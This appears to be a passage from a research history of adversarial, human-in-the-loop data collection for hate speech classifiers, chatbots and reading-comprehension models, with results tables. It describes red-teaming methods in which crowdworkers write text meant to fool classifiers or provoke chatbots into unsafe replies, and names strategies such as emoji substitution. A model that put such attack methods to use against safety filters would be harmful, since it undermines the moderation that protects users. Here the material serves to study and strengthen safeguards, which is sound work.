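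Vidgen's annotators worked from written guidelines, whereas Dinan's crowdworkers had mostly used their own judgement about what was offensive. The guidelines defined hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation, and listed 29 groups to focus on. They excluded abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals, so the team took a position on whether a dominant group can be a target. From the second round on, annotators also recorded the type of hate: derogation, threats, dehumanisation, support for hateful groups or events, or "animosity", meaning implied abuse.

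The first model in the loop was a RoBERTa classifier the team had trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. In round 1, annotators attacked it however they liked. In round 2, they worked from a list of ten strategies for hateful entries and twelve for harmless ones, such as expressing hate in positive words or swearing at an object. Earlier research suggested that classifiers would find these difficult. In round 3, annotators took inspiration from real hateful websites, though they had to substantially change whatever they found. In round 4, each annotator concentrated on one group, read forums about it and looked for harmless discussions that a classifier might block. Annotators wrote harmless entries as well as hateful ones, which avoided the one-sidedness of Dinan's rounds. In the final dataset, 54% of entries were hateful.

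In Round 2, some annotators wrote templates, repeating the same sentence with a different group each time, partly to raise their success rate. The team banned templates. The model did well at first, when the same annotators wrote both the training and the test entries, but its performance "dropped substantially" when the team held out some annotators' work entirely. About half of each published test set therefore comes from annotators whose work is absent from training, although they also attacked the model under the same guidelines.

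Checkers agreed less as the entries became more realistic. Agreement on the original entries was 0.82 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These figures count an entry as disputed even if a checker only thought it unrealistic. Still, some of the model's later errors were probably on messages that careful people would label differently.

### Paired edits and contrast sets

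In rounds 2 to 4, annotators also edited a copy of each original entry to give it the opposite label. They had to change as little as possible, keep the text realistic and make the new label clear. The team collected about 15,000 of these edits.

To take an invented example, an annotator might start from "Immigrants are ruining this town." Changing the target gives "Potholes are ruining this town", and changing the sentiment gives "Immigrants are reviving this town." Both edits are harmless. Suppose a crude classifier adds a weight $g$ when a sentence names a protected group and a weight $a$ when it contains an attack, and blocks the sentence if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. To block the original, it needs only

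$$g + a > t$$

It can meet that condition with $g$ alone, by blocking every sentence that mentions immigrants. The edits add two more conditions:

$$a \le t \qquad\qquad g \le t$$

To identify hate speech, a classifier then has to consider both the group and the attack. An original in the dataset usually had only one edited version, so each pair ruled out one shortcut and other pairs had to rule out the rest.

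Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had proposed such edits as a way of testing models. For an original text $x$, a contrast set is a sample of nearby texts $x'$ with their correct labels $y'$:

$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is small. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so experts decide what counts as a small change, and they usually choose changes that flip the label. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it correctly labels every text in the set, including the original.

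Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, a BERT model classified 93.8% of the original texts and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. On a task about whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, the leading model's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original examples to 61.1% on the edited ones, and it was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. People scored almost the same on the original film reviews (94.3%) as on the edited ones (93.9%).

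Consistency comes closer to measuring boundary generalization than an error rate under attack does, because the edits fall on both sides of the boundary and don't depend on one model's weaknesses. But it can only show that a boundary is misplaced, not that it is correct, because a model that passes may still misclassify nearby text that the test doesn't include.

Gardner's team built its contrast sets without using a model, so that the sets wouldn't reflect one model's failings. Vidgen's annotators also made their edits without seeing the model's answers. Gardner's team kept contrast sets out of training in case a model learned new shortcuts from the edits, but Vidgen's team trained on most of its edited entries. Some of the later improvement on edited entries may therefore come from learning how these annotators edit. Vidgen's published scores also count each entry separately, so they don't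 show how often the model got both halves of a pair right.

### What the hate speech rounds achieved

The model became harder to fool, though most of the improvement came early:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Error rate, all entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Error rate, hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
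| Error rate, harmless entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

The rates after round 1 are lower but not quite comparable with round 1's, because they appear to include the edited copies. These copies made up half of the entries from round 2 on, and their writers had no feedback from the model. Over-refusal was the larger problem at first, but missed harms had overtaken it by the end. The model handled blunt hate much better than subtle hate. Across rounds 2 to 4, only 18.2% of threats fooled it, compared with 46.4% of animosity and 55.4% of support for hateful groups or events.

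The held-out scores are more informative about which rounds helped. The next table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, for the model attacked in each round:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
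| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on round 1 doubled the score on round 1's own test but did not improve scores on the tests for rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 to the training data raised those scores by about 14 points. A model trained on round 2 alone, roughly 8,000 entries, scored 74.9 on the round 4 test, almost as high as the model trained on all the older data and three rounds of attacks. The team introduced the list of strategies, the paired edits and stricter checking all at once, so nobody can tell which of them made round 2's examples unusually useful.

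After that, the held-out scores barely changed. Round 3's examples added about one point on the round 4 test, roughly as much as scores vary between repeated training runs. In a separate comparison, adding round 4's training examples lowered the score on the round 4 test from 73.9 to 72.9. Annotators were still fooling the model more than a quarter of the time.

### HateCheck

Vidgen's team also wanted a test from outside the rounds. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had built one, *HateCheck* (2020), from short sentences that each check for a particular weakness. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems blocked people for quoting abuse in order to condemn it. The suite has 3,728 sentences in 29 groups, of which 18 contain different expressions of hate and 11 contain harmless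 sentences that resemble them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages.

The suite showed that Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, often flagged harmless sentences as hateful. Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful sentences but labelled only 48.2% of the harmless ones correctly. It was right on 3.8% of the harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

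Vidgen's first model scored 60% on HateCheck and the round 4 model scored 95%, though Kiela and colleagues give 94% for the final model. After round 1, the retrained model correctly classified 91% of the hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than before retraining. Round 1 had no paired edits, and nearly two thirds of its entries were hateful, so the model may have learned to flag more of everything. The round 4 model correctly classified 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones, so its higher score did not come simply from flagging more sentences.

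This is good evidence that the rounds fixed known weaknesses, but HateCheck was not fully independent of the rounds. Annotators' strategies in round 2 target many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck, and the two papers share two authors. Vidgen's team found 21 matches between the datasets after ignoring capitals and punctuation. HateCheck also deliberately leaves out disputed cases. Röttger and colleagues dropped humour, for example, because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model can handle the messages on which a developer most needs help.

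### Emoji as a known blind spot

Vidgen's annotators had written almost entirely in words, so their final model was trained on few emoji. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) used that gap to test whether rounds can repair a known weakness. They first wrote HatemojiCheck, a suite of 3,930 short statements in the style of HateCheck. A model trained on all four earlier rounds detected 33% of hateful statements in which an emoji replaced the name of the group, and 3% of those in which emoji replaced both the name and the threat or insult.

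Ten trained annotators then attacked the model in three weekly rounds, numbered five to seven to continue Vidgen's series. As before, they wrote an edited copy of every entry, and they produced 5,912 entries in all. Different annotators had checked the labels in HatemojiCheck.

| | Before the emoji rounds | After round 5 | After round 6 | After round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatemojiCheck accuracy | 77.9% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
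| F1 on held-out emoji entries | 49.0 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| F1 on held-out text entries | 84.7 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 84.4 |

One round of about 2,000 entries produced nearly all the improvement and barely reduced performance on ordinary text. After that round, the model caught 83% of the statements in which an emoji replaced the group's name. The next two rounds produced no measurable gains on either emoji test. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the gains "quickly saturate".

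The attackers' success rate also levelled off, but it stayed high. More than 60% of original entries fooled the model in round 5. The rate fell by 24 percentage points in round 6 and by only one more in round 7, remaining above a third. Annotators still found many errors in rounds 6 and 7, but training on those errors didn't help with new cases. Kirk's team mentions that annotators can run out of ideas and start producing simplistic entries. The trial was also short, with ten people working for three weeks, and HatemojiCheck's short statements may be too simple to show subtler improvements.

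Some over-refusal also remained. The model correctly classified neutral sentences without emoji saying that someone's new manager belongs to a certain group 45% of the time after round 5 and 43% after round 6. Every entry in these rounds had to contain an emoji, so the annotators couldn't submit sentences like these, which could have corrected the mistake.

### From single messages to conversations

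All these rounds tested a classifier on messages that people had written, but a company that runs a chatbot also needs to catch offensive text that the chatbot generates. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to hold a natural conversation with a chatbot while trying to get it to generate something unsafe. The researchers could then use these conversations to train another model to detect unsafe text.

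The paper's earlier version, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), describes the procedure. Each conversation had 14 turns. After every reply from the chatbot, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe, and for unsafe replies estimated whether under 10%, under half or over half of people would object. There was also an option for replies that almost nobody would mind. Three other people then verified the labels. This provided a way to decide whether an attack had succeeded when the model writes free text and no answer key exists, a problem that Kiela and colleagues left mostly open.

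Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those, so roughly a quarter of the chatbots' messages were offensive. Workers often elicited these replies by being offensive themselves. More than 42% of the conversations contain at least three unsafe messages or probing questions from the worker.

The researchers trained a classifier to judge each message in the context of the preceding conversation, and used it to check both the user's and the chatbot's messages. When it flagged a message, the system gave a stock reply or changed the subject. They reported that this system was safer than the same one with existing classifiers. They also had people rate how engaging the chatbots were, because a chatbot can avoid giving offense by dodging every question. The test of resistance to attack was small.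 According to the project's instructions, it consisted of 180 conversations, and people judged only the last reply in each.

This set-up resembles the later jailbreak bounties, though it took little effort to get unsafe replies from the chatbots of 2020. Xu and colleagues found serious safety problems in all three standard systems they examined: GPT-2, DialoGPT and Facebook's own BlenderBot.

### What became of the platform

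Kiela's team had promised that anyone would be able to set up a task on Dynabench. *Dynatask* (2022) presented the software for doing so, and by then the site's tasks included machine translation and questions about images. The paper still described Adversarial NLI as an ongoing project. MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf tests of computing hardware, formed a working group to develop the platform.

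Dynabench was originally meant to run endless rounds, but the published hate speech series appears to stop at round 7, and it is unclear whether Dynabench is still collecting new rounds in 2026. Researchers still use the existing data. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how well classifiers keep up with changes in hateful language, calls Dynabench's collection the only dynamic hate speech benchmark, but uses it as a fixed test of 4,120 entries. It also repeats one of the first objections to the project, warning that training on several rounds of attacks risks creating unrealistic data.

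## Whether adversarial examples help beyond their own test sets, 2020–2021

A model trained on examples that fooled it usually does better on similar examples, whether it has learned more about the category or only what its attackers tend to write. To distinguish between the two, researchers need a comparison model trained on ordinary data and a test set written by neither the attackers nor the people who wrote the ordinary data, and few of the early rounds had both.

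The first careful comparisons used reading comprehension, which isn't a safety task. But people agree more readily on correct answers than on what counts as hateful, and researchers already had many question sets from other sources to test on.

### Three opponents of increasing strength

For *Beat the AI*, Max Bartolo and four colleagues at University College London collected questions written to defeat three models: BiDAF, an older and weaker design, then BERT, then RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, about 88,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages without trying to beat a model. The team scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the question writer's. The model won if it scored above 40%, and the team kept only the questions it lost. Workers won 59% of the time against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa.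 The team collected 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions against each model.

The next table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. NaturalQuestions consists of questions people typed into Google's search engine.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
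| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on each of the three adversarial sets greatly improved RoBERTa's performance on adversarial tests. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, training on questions that had fooled BiDAF worked almost as well as training on those that had fooled RoBERTa itself. Because the two models have very different designs, this is an encouraging sign that attacks collected against current models may still be useful for later ones.

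Training on questions that had fooled a stronger model gave worse results on ordinary questions. The SQuAD column is a slightly unfair comparison, because the SQuAD-trained model had seen questions from the same source. NaturalQuestions is fairer, and there training on the questions that had fooled BiDAF scored four points higher than training on SQuAD, while training on those that had fooled RoBERTa scored about a point lower. When Bartolo's team trained BERT instead, the questions that had fooled BiDAF again gave the best result on NaturalQuestions (69.8) and those that had fooled RoBERTa the worst (62.4), with SQuAD in between.

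One explanation is that people have to write stranger questions to fool a strong model. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those that had fooled BiDAF, and questions that required several steps of inference became more common as the model improved. Another is that a model may be unable to learn from questions designed to defeat it. This was clearly true of BiDAF. After training on questions that had fooled it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on a test set of such questions, lower than after training on SQuAD, and its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

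Training on the adversarial sets also raised RoBERTa's score on DROP, another reading test, from 39.4 to between 51 and 55. But DROP's writers had faced a BiDAF model too, so this gain is further evidence about adversarial tests and little evidence about ordinary ones. SQuAD is a problematic baseline because its writers were different people, working years earlier under different instructions. Whether the writers faced a model was therefore only one of the differences between the training sets.

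### A randomised study

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) assigned crowdworkers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a model of about the same ability, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, read nearly the same instructions and earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about \$50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions from 741 writers.

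The researchers also matched the training sets. For each passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT, they counted the questions that did. They then built three sets with that number of questions per passage:

- the questions that fooled BERT
- a random sample of what BERT's attackers wrote, whether or not it fooled BERT
- a random sample from the workers who had no model to attack

Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers repeated the process for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions per set. Including a random sample of attackers' questions let them separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

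The table shows how often RoBERTa, which nobody attacked in this study, gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the three BERT sets. The last column is the average of its published scores on twelve question sets from other sources, ranging from biomedical questions to school exams.

| Training questions | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa in *Beat the AI* | Ordinary questions from this study | Twelve outside sets |
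|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 21.9 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| All attackers' questions, sampled | 48.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| No model | 42.9 | 12.8 | 74.4 | 43.9 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its scores on both adversarial tests but lowered its average on twelve outside test sets by 5.9 points. Excluding DROP, where adversarial training helped by about ten points, the average fell by 7.3 points. BERT lost more, averaging 33.2 on the twelve outside sets after training on ordinary questions and 23.4 after training on the questions that had fooled it. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve.

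Most of RoBERTa's drop in performance came from discarding the failed attacks. When the training data included them, RoBERTa kept nearly all of its gain on the adversarial tests and scored within 1.3 points of RoBERTa trained on ordinary data on the outside test sets. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that the process of attacking may matter more than whether an attack succeeds. This supports the Adversarial NLI team's earlier decision to include in its training set the examples its model had answered correctly.

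In sets of 1,130 held-out questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attackers' questions and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so the attackers asked for them less often, and the successful attacks included even fewer such questions. A model trained on the successful attacks therefore gets less practice at questions that are common in ordinary data.

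A safety classifier could fail in the same way, because attackers avoid the blunt insults it already catches. Results from the 2019 offensive-language rounds are consistent with this. The final classifier did worse on ordinary offensive messages than the one trained on ordinary data, though the comparison somewhat favours the latter because its training and test messages came from the same source.

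The study's main limitation is that it covered a single round. Attackers faced one fixed version of each model and never attacked a retrained one. A later experiment with twenty rounds challenged whether the conclusion held beyond one round.

### Different without being better

While Kaushik's team studied whether attacks make good training data, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that they don't make good tests. Bowman and Dahl shared the Dynabench team's dissatisfaction with the standard language tests, but said that collecting current models' failures would not be enough to make a good one.

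They had two main worries. A test made up of one model's failures leaves out whatever that model already does well, so a new model could get worse at those things without scoring lower. A new model can also top the ranking by making different mistakes from the attacked model, even if it makes just as many. Researchers might then build models that are "different without being better", for instance by avoiding the text that the attacked model had trained on.

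This kind of selection can even make a worse model rank above a better one. Suppose two safety classifiers, A and B, label the same 1,000 messages. A gets 100 wrong and B gets 150 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong.

| Test set | Messages | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Messages that fooled A | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Messages that fooled B | 150 | 67% | 0% |

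A is the better classifier. If the developers put A in the loop and test both classifiers on A's failures, B wins by 50 percentage points. A wins by 67 points if they put B in the loop instead. B could be much worse and still win the test on A's failures. If B got 500 messages wrong, including 99 of A's 100 errors, it would score 1% on that test and A would score 0%.

The randomised study had a similar result. Before training on any of the new questions, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BERT performed almost equally well on an ordinary validation set, answering 74.2%, 73.5% and 73.3% of questions exactly right. On the questions that had fooled ELECTRA, RoBERTa scored 49.2%, BERT 23.3% and ELECTRA zero.

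Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection with 18 models and four existing datasets. Having people attack all 18 models would have cost too much, so they used an automatic filter called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of random parts of the data. It then removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right and repeats the process on the rest. The remaining examples are hard given what that model has learned. The researchers filtered each dataset once for every model and tested all 18 models on every filtered dataset.

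Filtering with a stronger model produced a harder test for nearly every model. On MultiNLI, one of the inference datasets behind Adversarial NLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also depended on which model was used to filter. Apart from the weakest, which could not rank any lower, models typically dropped several places when they were used as the filter, and none rose.

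Phang and colleagues acknowledged that chance could also explain the unstable rankings. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky guesses can move one of them several places. But chance doesn't explain why models consistently dropped on their own tests, so those drops are the stronger evidence for the objection.

The filter also tended to keep disputed examples. Five people had labelled each test example in two of the datasets, and the stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed about the examples that remained. Some of these examples may be difficult but have a clear answer, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so a model marked wrong on them may only have given the answer that a minority of the labellers chose.

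These findings concern software that filters existing examples, and people who write new ones might behave differently. Phang's team therefore also took models trained only on ordinary data and tested them on Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions. Both sets were hard for every model, and RoBERTa again fell well below chance on the two Adversarial NLI rounds that had targeted it. However, only two of the 18 models had been targets when people wrote these sets, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about human attacks. Human attacks may be worse in one respect, because the filter can only choose among existing examples, while a person who finds a model's weakness can write many more examples of it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* raised a related concern in 2023, that large numbers of adversarial examples would give rare events too much weight.

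### Attacking several models at once

Supporters of adversarial data collection had several replies. One was to put more than one model in the loop. *Beat the AI* suggested this after finding that retrained copies of a model could answer some of the questions the original had answered wrongly.

In the example above, the developers could test on all 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 messages that fooled either classifier. A gets 100 right (50%) and B gets 50 right (25%), so the better classifier is ahead again. Such a test always ranks the models in the loop correctly if it includes all of their errors, because the model with fewer errors overall then also has fewer on the test.

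The ranking doesn't work for a new classifier that wasn't used to select the 200 messages. Suppose classifier C gets 160 of the 1,000 messages wrong, the most of the three, but only 40 of its errors are among those 200. C scores 80% and ranks first. Adding more models to the loop reduces a new classifier's advantage only if they make the kinds of mistakes it would make. The RoBERTa models used to collect Adversarial NLI shared most of their weaknesses, so using several of them did little to make the test fair to RoBERTa models as a group.

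Phang and colleagues thought that a varied group of models might reduce the unfairness, though it would require much more computing. But it wouldn't help with disputed labels, since every model they tried as a filter tended to select examples that had them. In the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) still listed groups of models in the loop as needing further work.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests whether models handle harmful medical requests in Japanese safely, illustrates how hard it is to check whether the remedy has worked. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. This is the opposite of adversarial selection, so it could make the five families look too safe. Its developers compared 15 models from these families with three outsiders on 2,345 questions and found a large difference. They attributed it to the strength of the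 Claude and GPT models in the larger group. This may be right, but three outsiders are too few to separate a model's quality from an unfair advantage. A better check in the same paper tested whether models did unusually well on conversations that their own family had generated, after subtracting the average score for each model and each question. Developers of adversarial tests could use the same correction to see whether a model does worse on attacks written against it than its general ability would predict.

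### Mixing attacks with ordinary data

Another reply was that models should not be trained on adversarial examples alone. When Bartolo's team trained RoBERTa on all of SQuAD plus questions that had fooled RoBERTa, its F1 on such questions rose from 26.7 to 45.9, while its F1 on SQuAD stayed level at 86.5. Adding all three adversarial sets raised the scores to 52.7 and 86.9. Kiela and colleagues cited results like these in defence of Dynabench, though they warned that the balance might not hold if one kind of example greatly outnumbered the other.

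The randomised study also tried mixing, and its results are less reassuring. Kaushik's team added each of the BERT sets to the 23,100 questions that their models had originally trained on. All the mixtures kept RoBERTa within about one point of its original score on familiar questions, as the defenders would expect. On the twelve outside sets the results differed:

| RoBERTa's training data | Average on outside sets |
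|---|---|
| Original questions only | 46.6 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 42.2 |
| Plus all attackers' questions, sampled | 47.0 |
| Plus ordinary new questions | 47.7 |

Adding successful attacks to its training data made RoBERTa worse on unfamiliar questions. BERT, the weaker model, gained about 9 points from successful attacks, but about 15 from the same number of ordinary questions. Mixing the two kinds of data therefore protects a model on the kind of text that the ordinary data came from. A developer who tests only on that kind of text could miss the damage elsewhere. To detect it in a safety classifier, the developer would need to test on messages from websites or groups of users that supplied none of the training data.

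Some evidence suggests that the quantity and variety of the attacks were part of the problem. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) used human attacks to train a question generator, then applied it to many more passages. Adding the generated questions improved results on nine of the same twelve outside sets. Crowdworkers fooled the resulting model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. So attacks can lead to broader improvement, at least after software has expanded them into a much larger set. The result doesn't show that the human questions alone would have done this.

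### Reporting both kinds of test

Mixing changes what a model learns, but it doesn't make a ranking based on one model's failures fairer. The simplest remedy is to publish an ordinary score beside the adversarial one. In the invented example, readers who saw the 90% and 85% scores would know not to trust B's lead on A's failures.

Ordinary tests become less informative as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but they estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. On optimistic assumptions, they put the cost of 500,000 examples with ten labels each at over \$1 million. The problem is acute for safety classifiers because the errors that matter are rare in ordinary traffic, so testing them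 without adversarial examples would be expensive.

Bowman and Dahl suggested keeping an ordinary test for regular use and holding occasional competitions in which people attack several systems separately. Each system would be scored by how hard it is to find valid examples that beat it. This avoids the reversal in the example because each classifier has its own attackers and isn't tested on examples made from another classifier's mistakes. It still requires attackers of equal skill and effort for every system, which is difficult to arrange.

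Publishing scores on both filtered and unfiltered questions can at least expose the effect of selection. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, dropped the questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then added new questions inspired by the remaining ones without filtering them. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. Those questions may also be easier in general, and scores from unrelated models would help to settle that. *Benchmark Inflation* also tried to build a fresh copy of the test, but had to leave out the filtered half because the version of GPT-3 used to select its questions was no longer available.

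## What happens after many rounds, 2021–2022

Kaushik's single-round study left open whether attacks are useful in later rounds, when people have to find new weaknesses in a model already trained on earlier attacks. One group of researchers investigated this by running 20 rounds, and another modelled repeated rounds mathematically.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Twenty rounds on the scale of Adversarial NLI would have taken years, so Eric Wallace, then an intern at Facebook AI Research, and three colleagues used a smaller task for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Crowdworkers wrote statements about only ten paragraphs, so a model could improve noticeably after even a small round. The paragraphs came from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and covered subjects such as Michael Faraday's childhood, early experiments on yellow fever and a crooked owner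 of a baseball team. The team used two labels, one for statements that definitely followed from their paragraph and one for all others. The second label merged two of the inference task's usual labels because people often disagree about whether a statement contradicts a passage or merely goes beyond it.

The team collected statements under three conditions at the same time:

- workers wrote with no model present
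- workers attacked a RoBERTa model that never changed
- workers attacked a RoBERTa model that started out identical, but that the team retrained after every round on everything collected so far

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in all, and nobody could work in more than one group. A round took about a day. The share of statements that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly level, while the share that fooled the updated model fell.

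Three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. The team kept the statement if all three agreed. Otherwise, two more people labelled it, and the team kept it only if four of the five agreed. Together with a rule against spam and garbled text, this removed 30% of the statements written with no model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one.

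For the final test, the team wanted statements that nobody had written to fool a model. Three of its members wrote 680 and five other researchers wrote 320, all about the same ten paragraphs. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each statement, and the team dropped the 21 for which fewer than ten workers chose the intended label. On the rest, individual workers were right 93.2% of the time. The test may still lean slightly towards adversarial data, because its writers loosely followed the categories Williams and colleagues had used to describe the attacks in Adversarial NLI.

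### A slow start and a late gain

For the first four rounds, RoBERTa did best when trained on ordinary data, much as Kaushik's results would suggest. After that, more ordinary data stopped improving its accuracy, but more adversarial data continued to. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%, and it was trained on about 770 fewer usable statements. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored in between, and all the differences were statistically significant.

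Wallace's team stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on its held-out validation data had begun to level off. The model was still almost nine points less accurate than humans, even with roughly 700 training statements for each paragraph.

An example written against the updated model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. The team still considered it better value, since adding more ordinary data no longer helped much. For a developer who can only afford a few small rounds, ordinary data is probably the better value, because in the early rounds it was both cheaper and more useful.

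The rounds here were also small. All 20 together produced fewer statements than the first round of Adversarial NLI, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much data a project has collected.

The team then trained ALBERT, a newer model that no worker had attacked, on each set of statements. It scored 69.1% before this training, 83.1% after training on ordinary data, 84.6% with attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with attacks on the updated model. RoBERTa's results followed the same order, which suggests that the attacks are also useful for training models other than the one they were written against. But the updated-model data led ordinary data by only 2.7 points, compared with about 5.5 for RoBERTa, and its lead over the fixed-model data amounts to about a dozen test questions. Most of ALBERT's improvement came from training on statements about those ten paragraphs, regardless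 of how they were collected.

### No gain outside the ten paragraphs

The results so far cover new statements about familiar paragraphs. Wallace's team also tried the final RoBERTa models on two tests with other passages. HANS checks whether a model treats a statement as following from a passage just because it repeats the passage's words. The "mismatched" part of MultiNLI's test draws on kinds of text absent from MultiNLI's training set. The models from all three conditions scored about the same on these tests as the RoBERTa model from before the first round.

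The MultiNLI result is less surprising, since the original model had already trained on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI examples and had little left to gain. The HANS result is more discouraging, because heavy word overlap was a weaker clue to the label in the statements written against the updated model than in the ordinary ones, so a model trained on the former should have relied less on overlap.

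Twenty rounds improved the model on cases nobody had submitted, but only on subjects that people had attacked hundreds of times. If safety classifiers behave the same way, months of attacks on ten dangerous topics could produce a classifier that handles new messages about those topics well but is no better on other topics. Wallace's team expected the same method to produce generally robust models if it were applied to many more passages. Their experiment doesn't test that, and each added passage would increase the cost.

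### Why the attacks helped

Wallace's team attributed the late gain to attacks that were more varied, were more complex and contained fewer accidental clues to the right label. To compare the three sets fairly, they cut each to 6,911 statements.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
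| Similarity to the closest other statement (0–100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Labels a model could guess without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Grammatical complexity also rose from round to round in the attacks on the updated model, but stayed flat in the other two sets. The team attributes the slow start to the difficulty of learning from a small collection of varied, difficult examples, and says the variety becomes an advantage once there is enough data.

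This is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational, since the team never varied one property while holding the others constant. The differences in variety are also small. Accidental clues can't explain why the updated model's data beat the fixed model's, because the labels in the two sets were about equally guessable. Nor do they clearly explain the lead over ordinary data. The ordinary set's labels were less balanced, so always guessing the more common one would have been right 58.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the updated model's set. This difference accounts for much of the gap in the last row.

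*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds of attacks on a German hate speech classifier, which produced 10,996 examples. With equal amounts of data, rounds of hand-written examples helped most, but combining rounds that used different collection methods improved the classifier more consistently. Changing what the attackers do between rounds may therefore matter more than adding rounds.

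### A mathematical model of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether a classifier must keep improving if the rounds continue. Their model of the process has three steps. Let $D$ be all the messages a developer cares about, $f$ their correct labels and $D_0$ the ordinary data at the start. In round $t$:

1. The developer trains a classifier $h_t$ on the current data $D_t$.
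2. Attackers return $\bar{D}_t$, which is the part of $D$ that $h_t$ gets wrong.
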